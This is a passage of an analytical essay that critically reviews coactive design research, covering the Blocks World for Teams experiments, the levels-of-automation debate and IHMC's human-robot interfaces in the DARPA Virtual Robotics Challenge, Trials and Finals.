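| Agent blocking the person at a door | Most often in treatment 4, by far | None given |

All three significant results come from rankings participants gave afterwards. With 24 people ranking four treatments, the test statistic would be 24 × 3 = 72 if everyone gave the same ranking. It reached 69 per cent of that maximum for opacity, 48 per cent for burden and 31 per cent for preference. People agreed strongly that the more autonomous agents were harder to follow, but much less about which agent they would like to play with again. Because the test compares all four treatments at once, it shows only that preferences differed somewhere among them. The claim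 that treatment 4 went too far needs a direct comparison between treatments 3 and 4, which Johnson and colleagues do not report.

The evidence on speed is weak. Treatment 4 was not the fastest for 83 per cent of the 24 participants, but if all four treatments were equally fast, it would still fail to come first for 75 per cent. The difference is two people, and chance alone would produce a result at least that lopsided about one time in four.

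Johnson and colleagues attribute the missing effect to noise. Completion times varied by about 160 seconds between runs, whereas a typical error, such as fetching a block the partner already had, added perhaps 30 seconds. This explanation is reasonable. If the 160 seconds is a standard deviation and the runs are independent, an average difference between two treatments over 24 people has a standard error of 160 × √2 ÷ √24, or about 46 seconds. A true penalty of 30 seconds would usually go undetected. But this also means the experiment could not have shown from completion times that autonomy hurt the team, even if it did.

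The errors are more informative, although only as observations. In treatments 1 to 3 the person chose the agent's colour, so the two could hold the same colour only if she made a mistake. In treatment 4 the agent chose without telling her. Treatment 4 also had the lightest workload but the most lost blocks, which fits the same explanation, although five out of ten is a very small count. Johnson and colleagues call both the drop in the agent's idle time and the rise in blocked doors "significant" without giving a statistic for either.

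The idle time shows that keeping an agent busy doesn't necessarily make it useful. The agent waited much less for commands in treatment 4 than in treatment 1, but the players entered about as many rooms and delivered about as many blocks, and the time to finish didn't improve proportionately.

Participants who ranked treatment 3 highest gave reasons such as "predictable", "ability to anticipate" and "automatic, but still have control". Some called its agent the cleverest, although the agent in treatment 4 could do strictly more. Another reason was "low burden", even though treatment 4 needed fewer commands. Johnson and colleagues take this as a hint that there may be kinds of burden other than giving the agent its tasks, but they do not say what these are.

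### What twelve people talked about

In the second experiment, twelve participants played in teams of two, three, four, five, six and eight. (Those sizes add up to 28, so people must have played in more than one team.) This time they could talk openly to one another. Johnson and colleagues varied the order of colours the team had to deliver. When the order is simple, players can largely bring blocks as they find them, but when it is complex, a player with a blue block may need to know whether somebody has already delivered the red one that comes before it.

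More complex orders led to more attempts at coordination. The job has only two basic tasks, finding and delivering, but the players talked about many other things. They told each other where they had seen particular colours, and they gave or asked for an update when somebody picked up a block. These exchanges typically made up about 60 per cent of all communication, and the share rose with the interdependence of the task. In the simpler games, players mostly described what was in the rooms and divided up the work, while in the more complex ones they mostly exchanged progress updates.

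Johnson and colleagues reported no statistical test of these results. A larger problem is that they present soft interdependence as a factor in performance but did not relate the talk to how well the teams did. They infer that the exchanges matter from how often people made them. This is some evidence, since busy players would probably drop a habit that only wasted time, but people also chat when it does them no good. A direct test would compare the times of teams that play with progress updates and teams that play without them. The messages behind the 60 per cent figure are most useful to a designer as a list of candidates, since they are the kinds people choose to send when nothing stops them.

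### From the data to the principle

The argument that Johnson's group draws from this work has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Automating part of a joint task changes the rest of the task.
2. If nobody supports the dependencies that this creates, more autonomy can make the team perform worse.
3. Therefore interdependence should shape autonomy: designers should decide what to automate, and how, in light of who will depend on whom.

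The step from treatment 3 to treatment 4 is a good counterexample to the substitution myth, which denies the opening premise. That step moved the choice of the next block from the person to the agent. Her own avatar worked as before, but picking a block for herself now depended on a choice she couldn't see, and the two players began to duplicate each other's work. Johnson and colleagues admit that this is obvious in such a simple game, and it is hard to find anybody who disputes it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, one of the main works in the levels tradition, state that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". The myth is better understood as a mistake designers make in practice than as a theory that people defend.

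The experiments only partly support the claim that team performance can fall as an agent becomes more autonomous. Participants found the most autonomous agent harder to follow and tended to like it less than the next most autonomous one, and the errors also suggest a decline. The completion times don't establish one, although the 2015 account lists time, along with errors and rankings, as showing a point beyond which performance fell. The 2012 article is more careful and calls the evaluation "initial" and "limited".

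The game's simplicity could bias the results in either direction. A lost block wasted only about half a minute, whereas two robots reaching for the same valve could do much more harm. The agent also made no errors, so the experiment left out automation failures, where an unprepared person often does the most damage. Both features would tend to understate the harm from unsupported autonomy. On the other hand, an agent that communicates almost nothing is an extreme case. Johnson and colleagues defend it by citing published examples of similarly opaque systems, but a modern designer would be unlikely to leave out a message as basic as "I am fetching the red one".

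The main gap in the argument for the conclusion is that the experiment never tested that message. It varied autonomy but gave almost no support for interdependence in any treatment. To show that support solves the problem, it would have needed a second version of each treatment in which the agent announced its choices. Without that comparison, the data support stopping at treatment 3 equally well. An announcement would also be easy to add to the finished agent, since the chosen colour is already available in its software. The game therefore gives no evidence for the further claim that designers have to plan for interdependence from the beginning. That claim rests on cases like Fong's rover, whose software could use a person's answer only because he had built it to accept one.

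A later study, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman's (2022) *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, came closer to the missing comparison. In it, 72 people worked with a virtual robot in a game much like Blocks World for Teams, with victims to rescue in place of blocks. One version of the robot was silent, one stated what it was doing, one also explained why, and one adapted its messages to their relevance and the time pressure. Each participant worked with one version, once with low interdependence and once with high. In general, participants trusted the communicating robots more and understood them better, with no evidence of a higher workload. When interdependence was high, participants with the explaining robot were more aware of the situation than those with the silent one. Awareness was also more strongly correlated with team performance when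 interdependence was high, as coactive design would predict.

Trust and team performance were lower, and workload was higher, in the high-interdependence condition than in the low one. In the low condition, the person and the robot each had four victims to rescue and a separate drop zone. In the high condition, they shared eight victims and one drop zone, and the robot could no longer carry critically injured adults or tell boys from girls. Because the high condition combined more need for coordination with a less capable robot, the comparison can't separate the two effects or show that interdependence itself is bad for teams.

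More communication is not always better. Verhagen and colleagues review earlier studies in Blocks World for Teams and report mixed results. Li, Sun and Miller found that an agent that shared its goals with a person was more effective than one that shared both its goals and what it knew about the rooms. In a study by Harbers and colleagues, explanations improved the human players' experience but not always the team's performance. Both findings are consistent with the principle of providing enough support for a chosen relationship. They count against treating the 60 per cent in the second experiment as a reason to have agents report everything.

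The principle is about the order in which designers make decisions, so an experiment on finished agents can test it only indirectly. It does not imply that designers should automate less, and in a later robot contest more automation was associated with better results.

### Whether levels of automation help designers

Johnson and colleagues ordered their four treatments using Sheridan and Verplank's levels and "neglect tolerance", which is how long a person can ignore a robot before it stops being productive. The levels separate treatment 3 from treatment 4 but give little guidance on treatments 1 and 2, because the person makes every decision in both. If a designer changed the agent in treatment 4 to announce each colour before setting out, it would still decide everything and stay at the same level, but the person could avoid fetching the same block.

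The main argument against using levels of autonomy as a design tool is that they rank how much the machine does, while the trouble in the game came from what the person could no longer see. In their 2011 article, Johnson and colleagues argued that function allocation, supervisory control, adjustable autonomy and several related approaches share this weakness, because each uses levels to measure the machine and to decide who does what. According to the National Academies review, other critics say that the scales lack scientific grounding, describe only fixed divisions of work, and treat people and machines as interchangeable.

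David Kaber and Mica Endsley, who have developed such scales, reject these criticisms. According to the National Academies' summary of their defence, levels give the vague word "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning by showing how people and machines can share control of a function. The two also argue that levels let researchers relate automation systematically to workload, awareness and performance, that levels can change during the work, and that designers have to make the decisions levels describe, whatever name they use.

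The best support for the defence is the lumberjack effect, named after the saying that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, drawing on their own meta-analysis of 18 studies. With more automation, people perform better and have a lower workload while the automation works, but when it fails they perform worse and are less aware of what the system is doing. The Blocks World agent never failed, so that experiment could not have found the effect. Drawing on such research, the National Academies advise that automation that gathers and combines information harms awareness least, while automation that carries out an entire function harms it most. Intermediate levels of automation help, but usually not enough to make up the loss.

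Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the pattern holds in complex work. Only four of the 18 studies used participants other than students. In those four, the meta-analysis found rank correlations between the degree of automation and routine performance of +1, 0, 0 and about −0.8, where +1 means that performance always rose with automation and −1 means that it always fell. Four studies are too few to rule out an effect, but they give designers of cockpits or control rooms very little evidence to rely on.

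Jamieson and Skraaning then tested licensed crews in a full nuclear control room simulator (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). Awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test. Their most damaging objection is that the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the support itself fails, whereas in the simulator a valve in the plant failed and the software that helped the crew with procedures kept working. One would expect good assistance to help with a broken valve. The study also measured awareness by asking how important various readings were, which an operator can know without knowing whether the valve is open or closed. It did not measure routine performance,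 and it had only eight crews in each condition. The crews' own ratings did show the predicted loss of involvement. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex work.

More recent evidence supports the effect in simpler settings. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students act as air traffic controllers in a simulation. For half of them, the software resolved conflicts between aircraft by itself. For the other half, it only highlighted pairs at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student had to judge whether the aircraft would come too close. In both groups the software missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts. Students with the less automated version resolved these missed conflicts faster. They had also been judging separations throughout, so their advantage may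 come as much from the kind of work they kept as from the amount. Because the participants were students, the result doesn't resolve Jamieson and Skraaning's objection.

The evidence on cars is less consistent. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, reports a study at Macquarie University in which drivers using automation overestimated their own awareness and recognised hazards more slowly than drivers who were steering. But Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some studies of partly automated driving find an unsuitable workload, while others find about the same workload as in manual driving.

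Even where levels of automation predict something, practitioners have found them hard to design or operate with. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the FAA on airlines that had begun with strict definitions of levels for their flight decks. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight management system independently, and the many possible combinations can't all be ranked on a single scale. After some experience, several airlines dropped the levels and let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone was finding levels useful, and nobody said yes. The car industry did adopt a scale, but it excludes automatic emergency braking and lane keeping assistance, which both affect how a car moves.

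Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, offer a way to separate two ideas that the scales run together. They note that Sheridan's levels take the machine's ability for granted and mostly specify a relationship: who may start, stop or interrupt an action. For ability, they propose a separate measure called fulfilment. Take all the courses of events a robot could produce in a given environment and time, and count the share that reach the goal without help:

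fulfilment = (courses that succeed) ÷ (all possible courses).

A thermostat that only has to keep a room cool scores 1 if it has a strong enough air conditioner and enough time, although it can do almost nothing else. The agent in treatment 4 would also score 1 if it had enough time, because it could always finish alone, and its score would be the same whether or not it told its partner which block it was fetching. Goodrich and colleagues therefore treat interaction separately, since one agent's behaviour can add to or interfere with what another achieves.

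The research on levels of automation is much more useful for warning designers than for helping them decide what to build. A designer who plans to automate a whole function should expect the people around it to lose track of what is happening, at least in simple work, and should plan for the automation to fail. The National Academies found few methods for analysing the interactions between people and machines in fine detail, and named the work of Johnson's group among the promising ones. When Jamieson and Skraaning worked on concepts for highly automated nuclear plants, they found no useful guidance in the research on levels about whether operators should deal with many separate agents or with one that represents the rest, or whether one person or the whole crew should talk to it. They are also wary of treating every problem as one of teamwork, because that can lead designers to rule out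 good solutions too early.

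## The DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge and the hose task

The Blocks World experiments left out nearly all support for coordination between the players. In 2013 the same group used coactive design to build IHMC's entry in the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge around such support. This was the first large application of the method.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the Virtual Robotics Challenge entirely in simulation in June 2013. It was the first round of a longer competition to develop robots that could help after disasters such as the one at the Fukushima nuclear plant. Each team wrote software for a simulated Atlas, a humanoid robot with 28 powered joints, a stereo camera and a laser range finder. An operator controlled the robot remotely.

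The challenge had three tasks. In the driving task, the robot had to climb into a utility vehicle, drive it along a road with obstacles and get out. In the walking task, it had to cross mud, hills and debris. In the hose task, it had to pick up a hose from a table, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve. Every team attempted each task five times. Each run lasted up to 30 minutes and was worth up to four points, so the maximum score was 60. DARPA varied the runs, for example by moving objects or making the valve stiffer, and did not tell the teams beforehand what would change.

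DARPA also restricted communication. According to DARPA (2013), data took 500 milliseconds to go to the robot and back, and the data allowance for a run varied from 900 megabits down to 60. Over 30 minutes, 60 megabits comes to about 33 kilobits a second. According to the team's final report, IHMC's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC)* (2017), one small, heavily compressed video frame a second took about 10 kilobits, and the laser data took another 10 to 20. The tightest limit was 64 bits a second, about enough to tell the robot once a second where to put a hand.

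DARPA set these limits to encourage teams to make their robots autonomous. IHMC's team instead designed for a robot and an operator working together, and accepted that communication between them would use some of the allowance. Johnson and colleagues say the coordination was worth this use of the allowance.

Twenty-six teams from eight countries qualified, and 22 of them scored. IHMC came first with 52 points, followed by Worcester Polytechnic Institute with 39 and MIT with 34. IHMC's and Worcester's robots each fell 12 times, while those of the other seven teams in the published results fell between 16 and 29 times. IHMC's lead came from the amount of work it completed, as it ranked fourth among these nine teams on saved bandwidth and third on saved time.

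### What the table showed about the hose

Johnson and colleagues illustrate their analysis with one part of one task, picking up the hose. Four of the steps in their table led to different design decisions:

| Step | Robot | Operator | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the steps up to the hose | Can balance by itself | Can add very little | Make the walking software reliable |
| Recognise the hose | Cannot | Can do it easily from video | Leave it to the operator |
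| Position the hand | Can, but not reliably | Can, but not reliably | Support both ways of doing it |
| Check the grasp | Cannot | Can, with a suitable view | Build the view |

The operator could not help with balance because of the delay. IHMC's software sent new commands to the joints 200 times a second, so a correction from the operator would have arrived at least 100 updates too late. If the walking software failed at this step, nobody could compensate.

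The team could have written software to recognise the hose, but they expected that it would never be as reliable as a person looking at the picture, so they left recognition to the operator. This created a new dependency, because the robot could not walk up to the hose or grasp it until the operator told it where the hose was and which way it was pointing. The design therefore needed a way for the operator to give the robot this information and correct it later.

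Positioning the hand gave the operator and robot the most options. The robot could try, and the operator could take over if it failed. The operator could also make the robot's attempt more reliable by giving it an updated position for the hose, and the software could help the operator position the hand more reliably by making the arm easier to steer. Steering the arm joint by joint is awkward because six joints together determine where the hand ends up.

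When the robot grasped the hose from the table, its hand covered the hose, so its camera did not show whether the grasp was good. The robot could not check this either. A designer could easily miss this problem by thinking of "grasp the hose" as one step that the robot either can or cannot do.

### The third-person view, the virtual hose and the previewed arm

The team met these requirements with an interface that combined live video with a three-dimensional model of the robot and its surroundings. The left side of the screen showed the video from the robot's viewpoint. The right side showed the model, which the operator could rotate to view the robot from any side, including from behind the hand.

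The virtual hose was a yellow model that the operator placed over the real one in the video or the three-dimensional view. The robot used the model's position to determine where to stand and where to reach. As the robot moved, errors built up in its estimate of its position, and the virtual hose drifted away from the sensor data for the real one. The operator could see this error, which the robot had not detected, and correct it by dragging the virtual hose back into place.

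The arm preview helped the operator judge the limits of Atlas's reach, which are hard for a person to estimate. The operator dragged a virtual hand to the desired position, and the software calculated joint angles that would bring the real hand there. Before the robot moved, the interface showed the resulting arm in green if the position was possible and in red if not. It also marked the region where the robot's hand could hold something, so the operator could turn the hand around the hose and approach it from another direction.

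These are the figures that Johnson and colleagues report for the five hose runs:

| Mechanism | Criterion it served | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Movable third-person view | Observability | 34 changes of perspective on average; 87% of the commands given through the two views |
| Virtual hose | Observability and directability | Used in all five runs; 34 adjustments after the first placement |
| Previewed arm | All three | 99% of arm commands |
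| Control of single joints | Directability | The remaining 1% of arm commands, needed in three of the five runs |

How often people use a mechanism is a poor guide to how much the work depends on it. Going by frequency, a designer short of time would have dropped the control of single joints (the last row), yet the team says it would have failed three of the five runs without it. Similarly, the 87 per cent shows that the operator preferred the third-person view, but not how many runs would have failed without it. The covered hose is a better argument for that view, because the operator had no other way to check it.

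The interface also had to provide this information within the data allowance. The software sent the operator only changes in the surroundings and stored more detail close to the robot than far away, so the hose appeared at a finer resolution than the table legs or walls. That was enough observability for the task, since the robot didn't need to handle the table or walls.

The walking task used a similar preview. The interface coloured each planned footstep according to its risk, based on its tilt and its distance from the previous step. The operator could move the destination until the risky steps disappeared, or adjust a single step. The operator had little to do on open, flat ground and could do more on difficult ground without switching the robot into a different mode.

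### Three versions of a grasping script

The team also tried to automate grasping and lifting the hose. It first recorded a sequence of actions that had worked and played it back. But the robot could not check its own grasp, and continuous playback gave the operator no chance to check it either, so the script continued even when the hand was slightly out of place. Johnson and colleagues reported many failures and judged the approach too brittle.

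They then changed the playback to go one step at a time and display each action before the robot performed it. The operator could now observe the current state, predict the next movement and stop the robot if something was wrong, but could not correct the movement. A hand two centimetres too far to the left, for example, meant abandoning the script and recording another.

The final version added directability. Each recorded action appeared in the interface as though the operator had just entered it, and the operator could change, repeat or skip it. According to IHMC, the software also stored the movements relative to an object, such as the hose, rather than to the room. The same script could therefore work wherever the hose lay, and the operator could correct the script by moving the virtual hose.

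The opaque version failed because the robot could not verify a grasp, a limitation already listed in the table. The team built that version anyway, so the episode is a better example of using the table to diagnose a failure than to predict one.

In the contest, the team ran 50 scripts over five hose runs, an average of ten per run. Half of the scripts ran without intervention. In an average run, the operator paused the scripts nine times to check on progress and corrected seven of their actions, which makes 35 corrections in about 25 scripts. Eight scripts still failed to achieve their purpose, and the team recovered from all eight failures by trying again, making adjustments or using another approach.

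A short calculation shows why recovery mattered so much. If 42 of 50 scripts succeed, the success rate is 84 per cent. If failures are independent, the chance that ten scripts in a row all succeed is

0.84¹⁰ ≈ 0.17.

Although each script looks fairly dependable by itself, only about one run in six would finish without a script failing. A team that had to give up whenever a script failed could therefore expect to finish about one hose run in five attempts.

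The 84 per cent includes the operator's help, so it does not measure how well the scripts would have worked alone. If every script the operator intervened in would otherwise have failed, the unaided rate would be at most 50 per cent, and the chance of ten successes in a row would be about one in a thousand. That is probably too pessimistic, because a careful operator will sometimes correct a movement that would have worked. The contest figures are not enough to determine the true rate.

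It is also doubtful that the failures were independent. A badly placed virtual hose could spoil several scripts in succession, which would concentrate the failures in fewer runs. If all eight had occurred in the same run, the other four would have had none. The published figures do not show how the failures were distributed across runs, so the 17 per cent illustrates how errors accumulate and is not an estimate of what would have happened.

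Recovering from every failed script did not mean a perfect score. The team received 19 of the 20 points for the hose task. In one full-score run the operator interface crashed, and in another the hose came unscrewed from the spigot. The missing point came from a run in which the robot fell and ended up under the table. (The final report gives two versions of what followed. In its list of runs, the robot got up and finished, whereas in the discussion it was stuck there until time ran out.)

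In the driving task, too, the automation worked only as long as the robot was where the programmers had assumed it would be. The vehicle left the road on a sharp turn, and the operator had to back it up to avoid a building. The automatic routine for selecting reverse failed because the jolt had moved the robot out of position. The operator could see what had gone wrong and put the vehicle into reverse by other means.

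### What winning can show about a design method

Johnson and colleagues overstate the case when they call the contest "an excellent evaluation of the relative effectiveness of different approaches" to designing human-machine systems. The ranking compares whole entries, and a team's score depends on its walking software, its operators and its handling of an imperfect simulator as well as on how it divided and supported the work. The method's inventors are also the ones describing its contribution, and there was no second IHMC team working without the method for comparison.

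Some of this can be untangled by looking at the separate tasks. Kohlbrecher, Conner and colleagues (2013), in *Overview of Team ViGIR's Approach to the Virtual Robotics Challenge*, give the scores of a German and American team that came sixth:

| Task | IHMC | ViGIR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 13 | 3 | 10 |
| Walking | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Hose | 19 | 6 | 13 |
| Total | 52 | 27 | 25 |

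The teams from third to eighth place had a similar distribution of points, so IHMC seems to have gained most of its lead over them on the hose and vehicle tasks. At first sight this favours coactive design, because the team uses the hose task to demonstrate the method. The scores also seem to rule out better walking as the explanation, since ViGIR earned 18 points for walking even though its robot could not walk through the mud and crawled backwards most of the way.

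But the published hose table covers only picking up the hose, which ViGIR could do reliably. ViGIR struggled to line the hose up with the standpipe, succeeding in one of five runs. MIT's team had trouble at the same point. *A Summary of Team MIT's Approach to the Virtual Robotics Challenge* (Tedrake, Fallon and colleagues, 2014) reports that inserting the nozzle took many attempts, with small manual adjustments each time. IHMC's operator could align the nozzle with the hand, or the hand with the spigot, with a single click on the virtual objects. If the interface helped IHMC win points in the hose task, it probably did so during alignment. That would still be a success for the virtual objects, but the published table does not explain it.

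Walking software also matters outside the walking task. ViGIR used a walking controller supplied by the organisers, which had a bug that stopped the robot from walking again after it had fallen and stood up. A robot that can only crawl has little chance of attaching a hose to a standpipe. IHMC used its own controller and could get its robot to stand up and continue after a fall.

In the driving task, much depended on a quirk of the simulator, which modelled the car seat as a sticky surface. ViGIR's robot slipped out of its sitting position in every run. MIT's robot got into the vehicle with a scripted jump, but landed in positions from which it could not drive. IHMC's engineers had found that the simulation became unstable when the robot sat down, so they made it hover just above the seat, balancing on its left hand and left foot. This solution was clever, but had nothing to do with interdependence.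 But the robot climbed in using the same kind of adjustable script that the team used for the hose, so the method may deserve part of the credit for those ten points.

Other teams arrived at similar mechanisms without coactive design. MIT's interface displayed a planned movement as a series of ghostly robots. The operator could move back and forth through them and change the plan before sending it, which gives much the same observability, predictability and directability as IHMC's previews. *A Coordinated Control Architecture for Disaster Response Robots* (2016), from the Texas company TRACLabs, describes the contest as primarily a problem of human-robot interaction, and TRACLabs' operator made all the high-level decisions. TRACLabs came fourth with 30 points, so relying on the operator was not enough to win, and neither was previewing the robot's plans.

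This doesn't refute the method, since the details of a mechanism can matter more than its general type. But it means we can't tell from the score whether the analysis led to a better interface, or whether a strong team built a good one and used the analysis to organise and describe the work.

The final report gives some reason to take the latter possibility seriously. Johnson and colleagues say that the team concentrated on walking because the table identified it as a critical step. IHMC says that the team started with walking because it was strong in walking algorithms, it already had simulation tools, and the contest simulator was in poor shape at the time. Both reasons may have played a part, but the team would very likely have concentrated on walking even without the table.

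The claim that the method saved the team from investing in complex perception and planning has a similar problem. For the driving task, the engineers wrote two autonomous driving algorithms. The software estimated the ground plane from stereo images, separated road from obstacles and compared possible paths. They ran out of time to integrate and test this work fully, artifacts in the simulation also caused problems, and in the contest the operator drove with the arrow keys. The team did save effort on recognising the hose, but in the driving task it relied on the operator after doing much of the work that the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

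The operators were also very well prepared. Anyone on the team could try out, but to qualify they had to complete a task many times and be very likely to get all four points. Operators had to qualify again whenever the software changed. They practised on courses harder than DARPA's examples, with steeper hills, thicker mud and a heavier hose connector. Each operator ran only one event and had a co-pilot. IHMC compares the contest to a sport and credits its success partly to this training. A less practised operator might well have found the same interface bewildering.

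Luck in a single run is a less convincing explanation for IHMC's win. Its driving scores were erratic, at 1, 1, 3, 4 and 4 points, but its walking and hose scores alone total 39, which equals the runner-up's total for all three tasks. The win is fairly clear evidence that IHMC's entry was the best, but why it was the best remains uncertain.

A more useful test would have kept the robot, the walking software and the operators the same and varied only the support for interdependence. IHMC was well placed to run one, with a simulator, several qualified operators for each task and three versions of the grasping script. The scripts come closest to a controlled comparison, because the team changed one feature at a time and observed what still went wrong, but it published success rates only for the final version. The developers' own account of how the earlier versions failed is credible evidence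 that they were worse, but it doesn't show how much each change improved the result.

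## Humanoid robots from the DARPA contests to door opening

After winning the simulated contest, IHMC had to make its approach work on a real Atlas robot. The real robot's sensors had errors that the simulator had not reproduced, so the arm could be some distance from the position its joint sensors indicated. This made the arm preview less reliable, because it used those joint readings to calculate each movement. IHMC therefore included the robot's own body in the laser data shown to the operator, who could compare the arm's position there with the position from the joint sensors and allow for the difference.

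Atlas also could not turn its head from side to side. The team combined the view from the head with those from wide-angle cameras on the chest and projected the result onto the inside of a virtual dome. The operator could then look around while the robot's head stayed still.

### Second place at the 2013 Trials

DARPA held the Trials in Florida in December 2013, with eight separate tasks. IHMC decided at the start not to prepare for driving because preparing would have taken too much time and money. It ran out of time to practise on the ladder and scored nothing there. It still came second overall and won awards for the best performance on two tasks.

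The team predicted its scores fairly accurately. It expected full marks for the wall, door, valve and terrain tasks, but only two of four points for the hose, because it had threaded the hose onto the spigot only once in many attempts in the laboratory. It scored all four in the contest. The main unexpected setback was a fall during the valve task. The robot had to squat to reach the valves, which took its knees to their limits, and the team knew the right knee was prone to failure. The operators forgot to make the robot stand up before it walked, and the knee collapsed.

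The operators knew enough to prevent this fall, but they needed a reminder or a robot that would not start walking from a squat. Even if an interdependence table accurately records a weak knee, the team may still have to remember it under pressure.

An episode before the Trials tested one of the method's principles, that designers can separate teamwork from taskwork. IHMC's walking controller was not ready for the qualifying deadline, so a few engineers connected the operator interface to the controller that Boston Dynamics supplied with each robot, and the team qualified. Some of the interface's functions had no match in the Boston Dynamics controller, and the engineers needed the company's help to resolve this.

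### Two runs at the 2015 Finals

The Finals took place in Pomona, California, in June 2015, with 23 teams. Each robot had an hour to drive a vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross or clear rubble, and climb stairs. Each task was worth one point, and teams had one run on each of two days.

IHMC's robot scored seven points on the first day and fell twice. On the second day the team deliberately ran it more slowly, and it completed all eight tasks in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. The team won second place and $1 million. According to a paper by a rival team, the robot then fell over while celebrating.

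IHMC's summary attributes one of the first day's falls to operator error and the other to a software mistake, but its detailed account is more complicated. The first fall happened as Atlas stepped down from a flat cinder block to a tilted one. Atlas's ankles have a limited range of motion, so on such steps the operators normally made the robot lean forward and stand taller. This time they did not, because they had not realised the step required it. The second fall, on the stairs, resulted from a rush to finish, a bug in the stair-climbing code, and a wobble that the team thought the earlier fall had caused.

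"Operator error" is therefore a poor description of the first fall if the aim is to prevent another. The limit was in the robot's ankle, and a footstep planner could in principle have checked the planned step against it and warned the operator. In coactive design terms, the team lacked observability at that point, although its interface provided a great deal elsewhere.

IHMC reports that during practice the robot succeeded in more than four out of five attempts at every task. Small risks add up over eight tasks, as they did over the grasping scripts. If failures were independent, a success rate of 80 per cent per task would give a clean run only about one time in six, and even 90 per cent would give one less than half the time, so it is not surprising that a well-prepared team needed its second run.

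Four people worked in IHMC's control room, but only one controlled the robot. A co-pilot read out reminders from a checklist based on the team's mistakes in practice, and stepped in when the operator was about to make a mistake. Two others planned the order of the run and kept in touch with the people on the field. The co-pilot's help is an example of soft interdependence between two people. IHMC says its data showed that a co-pilot can prevent many failures, but it gives no count in its final report.

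In *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge*, Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues (2017) review all three contests and credit a refined version of coactive design with directing the team's limited resources to the most critical problems. They also acknowledge that the schedule left little room for experiments. As with the simulated contest, the inventors are judging their own method, with no comparison team.

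### A robot that stops and waits for a person

Worcester Polytechnic Institute, runner-up in the simulated contest, entered the Finals with Carnegie Mellon University as WPI-CMU, also using an Atlas. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues report in *No Falls, No Resets* that the team scored 14 of 16 points over the two days. Of the teams that attempted every task, it was the only one whose robot never fell or needed anyone to touch it.

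Its software continually estimated whether the robot was about to push itself over. It did so with the capture point, roughly the place on the ground where a moving robot would have to put its support in order to come to rest. WPI-CMU added a correction for forces from outside, such as a wall pressing on the hand:

corrected capture point = c + v√(z/g) + Δ.

Here c is the point on the ground below the robot's centre of mass, v is the speed of the centre of mass, z is its height, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and Δ is the shift due to outside forces and errors in the model. If the centre of mass is one metre up and drifts backwards at 10 centimetres a second, the speed term moves the calculated point back about 3 centimetres. If a wall also pushes the robot backwards with a force equal to 5 per cent of its weight, Δ moves the point back another 5 centimetres. The centre of mass may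 have hardly moved yet, which is why the team found that its position alone usually gave the warning too late.

When the point left a safe region between and under the feet, the software stopped the arms and held the robot's pose while it continued to balance. A person then worked out what to do. On the second day, the right forearm failed just as the robot began to cut the wall. The failure wedged the drill in the wall and pushed the robot backwards. The software froze the movement, and the operator recovered the robot. It did not score on the wall task but went on to the next one.

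On the first day, the operators noticed that the robot had put a foot down across two cinder blocks, which they could see through a camera on its knee. They stopped the robot and devised a way out. Either the operators or the robot could therefore call a halt, and the robot's slow walk made this practical. WPI-CMU used a nominal four seconds per step, although its controller could manage 0.8 seconds, so that the robot could pause at any point. The slow pace took up time, and the team's first run finished about 30 seconds inside the one-hour limit.

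This fits the three criteria closely. A frozen robot is predictable, the knee camera makes the trouble observable, and the slow step leaves time to direct the recovery. Because none of this came from an interdependence table, it is independent support for the criteria.

Atkeson and colleagues also describe a similar safeguard used by IHMC. While the arms were working, the interface beeped when the capture point was off by about 2 centimetres, and beeped faster as the error grew. At 4 centimetres the robot stopped its arms. Operators no longer had to preview every movement and check it three times for collisions. But the safeguard covered manipulation, and both of IHMC's falls on the first day happened while the robot was stepping.

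### What the independent evaluators found

DARPA selected the company Boston Engineering to lead a team studying human-robot interaction at the contests. Their study of the 2013 Trials linked more automation and fewer operators to better performance. This seems at first to conflict with the success of coactive design, since a team using it had won the simulated contest with a system that left much of the perception to a person.

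The Finals did not repeat the earlier result. In *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017) watched the operators of 20 of the 23 teams and concluded that balancing the abilities of operator and robot helped performance. Boston Engineering (2022) later wrote that a team's success did not depend on how much autonomy it used, even though DARPA had designed the event to favour autonomy.

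The way the evaluators classified control at the Finals helps reconcile the two findings. They ranked methods by the operator's effort. For handling objects, the lowest effort meant starting a prepared action with a click, and the highest meant setting individual joint angles. But most of the low-effort actions worked only because an operator had first placed a virtual model of the object in the robot's view of the scene, as IHMC's operators did. A design can therefore rank as highly automated on this scale and still depend on a person for the step that makes the automation possible. The scale measures how much work the operator has left, but not whether the operator can do that work well and intervene in the rest, which is what coactive design addresses.

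For the Finals, the evaluators recommended either using fewer operators or dividing a large crew by function, so that those in control know what is going on. IHMC did the second, with a crew of four and one person at the controls.

Of the interface techniques the evaluators compared, only simulating a movement before the robot executed it made a statistically significant difference. Highly trained teams that did this were more than 2.5 times as successful at completing tasks as teams without it. IHMC's previews of the arm and footsteps are examples of this technique, which directly supports predictability. This result is the best outside evidence from the contests for any part of the framework.

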